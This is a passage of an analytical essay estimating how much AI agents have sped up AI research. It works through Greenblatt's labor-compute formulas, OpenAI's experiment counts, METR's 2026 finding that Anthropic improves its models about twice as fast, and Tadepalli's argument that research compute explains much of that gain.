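| 300 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |
| 71 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 26 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

The choice of conversion matters even more than the exponent. The pace also rises much less than the labor, so 300 equivalents, four times the original labor, only about double the pace.

The figures in the table are upper bounds for their exponents because the formula's input is serial labor, while the invented laboratory's agents supply parallel labor. If quadrupling the number of researchers helps only as much as doubling the speed of the existing ones, 300 equivalents give a pace of 2^0.55 = 1.46 instead of 2.14.

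Better algorithms are also only one source of better models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to them and one third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate,

overall pace = 2/3 × pace of algorithmic progress + 1/3.

With 71 equivalents, the invented laboratory's models would improve 1.23 times as fast as before.

Greenblatt estimated that fourfold serial acceleration would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. He doubted that Anthropic had reached fourfold and guessed, with low confidence, that its serial acceleration was about 1.55 times. Under the formula, that would make overall progress 1.18 times as fast, which would be hard to notice in a year's benchmark scores.

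Estimates of the labor acceleration needed to double overall progress differ widely. Greenblatt's formula gives a factor of about 5.3, and he estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies around 8. Anthropic said that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean about 40 if the observed value was 4. Greenblatt considers that estimate far too high.

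Cotra herself estimates that a two- to threefold speedup in algorithms would at first require 4 to 9 times as much labor. The labor multiplier is the square of the speedup because she treats labor and compute as equally important. The requirement then rises, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. She suggests that Anthropic might need about 10 times as much labor after several months of fast progress.

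### Whether labor can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula implies that more labor always helps, even if a laboratory never buys another chip. This assumption matters for forecasts of self-improving AI. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two camps. One expects AI systems to find better algorithms, which make smarter systems that find still better ones, until several years of progress happen in one. The other agrees that progress would speed up, but expects something to stop the loop, such as a growing scarcity of new ideas or a dependence on chips.

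A more general formula includes both possibilities:

progress = (0.55 × Lʳ + 0.45 × Cʳ)^(1/r)

L and C are labor and compute relative to their starting levels, and r describes how easily one can replace the other. If r is negative, each is of little use without the other, while if r is positive, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. He is unsure which version is right but leans toward his own.

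The table shows the pace with fixed compute:

| Labor | Hard to replace compute (r = −1) | Greenblatt's formula | Easy to replace compute (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 times | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| 4 times | 1.70 | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| 100 times | 2.20 | 12.6 | 35.4 |

For the invented laboratory with 71 equivalents, the dispute hardly changes the estimate. With a hundred times the labor, the estimates differ by a factor of 16, and in the first column no amount of labor can raise the pace above 2.22. Modest speedups are therefore weak evidence about very large ones. To find out today which column is right, a laboratory would have to measure its rate of progress to within a few percent, as well as its labor.

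### OpenAI's experiment counts

One way to check whether agents speed up research is to count experiments. OpenAI's September post tracks experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use through 2026, reaching a record in August.

The following identity shows why OpenAI's caveat about its growing compute matters:

experiments per person = compute per person ÷ compute per experiment

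Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. If OpenAI's compute for experiments grew as fast, each person could have run four times as many experiments of the same size without help from agents. They could also have run more experiments by making each one smaller. OpenAI's post gives neither the compute per person nor the size of the experiments.

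The average can also fall while the organization runs more experiments. This happens if agents let engineers who rarely ran experiments start running a few, which raises the number of active experimenters. In August, new security restrictions also moved much of the computing in one kind of training from OpenAI's newest model to other models. If the replacement experiments were smaller, the restrictions may have contributed to the record.

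The count is still evidence that agents have removed some obstacles to launching experiments. It doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI learns from the results, because twenty variations of one idea count as twenty experiments, and a researcher may learn more from one well-chosen test.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 comes closer to measuring progress itself. According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi, Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

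Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, though they used free tokens. They saw internal data, including training compute, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

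The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got the growth factor of 1.9. Other analysis choices give 1.1 to 2.9, so the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include all the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

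The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

METR gives other reasons why the true speedup may be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and agents do best on those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

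METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution.

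Under Greenblatt's formulas, METR's range covers very different labor speedups. If all of the overall speedup came from faster labor and research compute kept to its old trend, an overall factor of 1.3 would require researchers to work about 2 times as fast, a factor of 2 would require 5.3, and a factor of 3 would require 12. Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain in informal polls, which, taken literally, would fit the top of METR's range, not its central estimate. Cotra's argument about ideas getting harder to find would reconcile a gain of about 10 with a doubling, but METR gives the polls little weight.

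Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents probably outnumber its employees at least two to one, but that doesn't mean progress will double. The same 30,000 agents could be consistent with almost any number in METR's range, depending on how many of them wait, fail or repeat each other's work.

The exact factor matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

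In August, Anthropic put the speedup just below a factor of two. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this was the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's risk report, and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. All these estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

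Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the roughly 100-page report. METR quotes Anthropic as explaining that it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of what works could speed up the whole industry. But the public has only a benchmark trend that some analyses put as low as 1.1, and METR's judgment about the redacted evidence.

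METR also looked for limits to further acceleration and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident about this either.

### How much of the speedup is due to compute

Growth in compute for experiments may have sped up even if growth in training compute did not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster growth in experiment compute would be the natural response to more productive researchers, and that accounting for it lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

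His argument uses Greenblatt's formula. Under it, the value of one more chip-hour is proportional to

(labor ÷ research compute)^0.55.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, this value rises, and the laboratory should add compute until the ratio returns to its original level, which takes K times as much compute. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. For the invented laboratory with 71 equivalents, 71% more compute would raise the pace from 1.34 to 1.71 times the original.

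Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, splits METR's 80% of the acceleration into 44% from AI and 36% from research compute. The remaining 20% has some other cause. Even by this calculation, compute accounts for less than half of the speedup.

Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on its chips. He has some indirect support. According to Barlark, he cites a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. But a compute bottleneck can also mean that the company did not add enough chips.

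One can test how much the result depends on a full adjustment. Let f be the fraction of the ideal increase in compute that Anthropic made, measured on a logarithmic scale. If researchers became four times as productive, quadrupling the compute means f = 1 and doubling it means f = 0.5. AI's share of the joint contribution is then

0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 × f).

| Adjustment made (f) | AI's share of the joint contribution | AI's share of the whole speedup |
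|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.73 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.31 | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 80% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half therefore holds only if Anthropic has made about three quarters of the adjustment. He considers slow adjustment implausible because laboratories constantly think about how to allocate their compute. OpenAI's experience in August partly supports him, since its researchers redirected most of the affected chips within a week. But switching chips from one model to another is easier than increasing the total number used for research, which requires buying more chips or taking them from training runs and customers.

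The price of additional compute therefore also matters. The argument assumes that each further chip-hour costs the same, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. Barlark reports that AI would reach an 80% share only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar threshold, about 2.4 times, for 80% of the joint contribution, which is 64% of the whole speedup. AI's share of the whole speedup would exceed half once the cost rose about 1.15 times per doubling.

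The exponents also matter. Even if Anthropic adjusted fully, AI would account for 56% of the whole speedup with a labor exponent of 0.7, but 24% with an exponent of 0.3. Tadepalli says his headline doesn't depend on the specific equation, but it does within the range Greenblatt finds plausible. Tadepalli supports a large role for compute by citing Epoch AI's estimates that laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff. This is reasonable evidence if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes.

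METR may already have counted the growth in research compute among the causes other than AI. If so, dividing the 80% again would subtract the effect of compute twice. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80%.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI would be the cause of both the productivity gain and the extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effects of restricting compute, and he uses it to argue for rules that do so.

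For example, suppose Anthropic's overall progress doubled because its researchers became 2.5 times as productive and its research compute rose by the same factor. If a rule had held that compute to its old trend, algorithmic progress would have been 2.5^0.55 = 1.66 times as fast as before, and overall progress 1.44 times as fast. The rule would have prevented more than half of the acceleration, even though AI had triggered all of it.

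Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by publishing how its compute for experiments grew over the year. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company planned to publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, but defended keeping secret exactly what drives the speedup.
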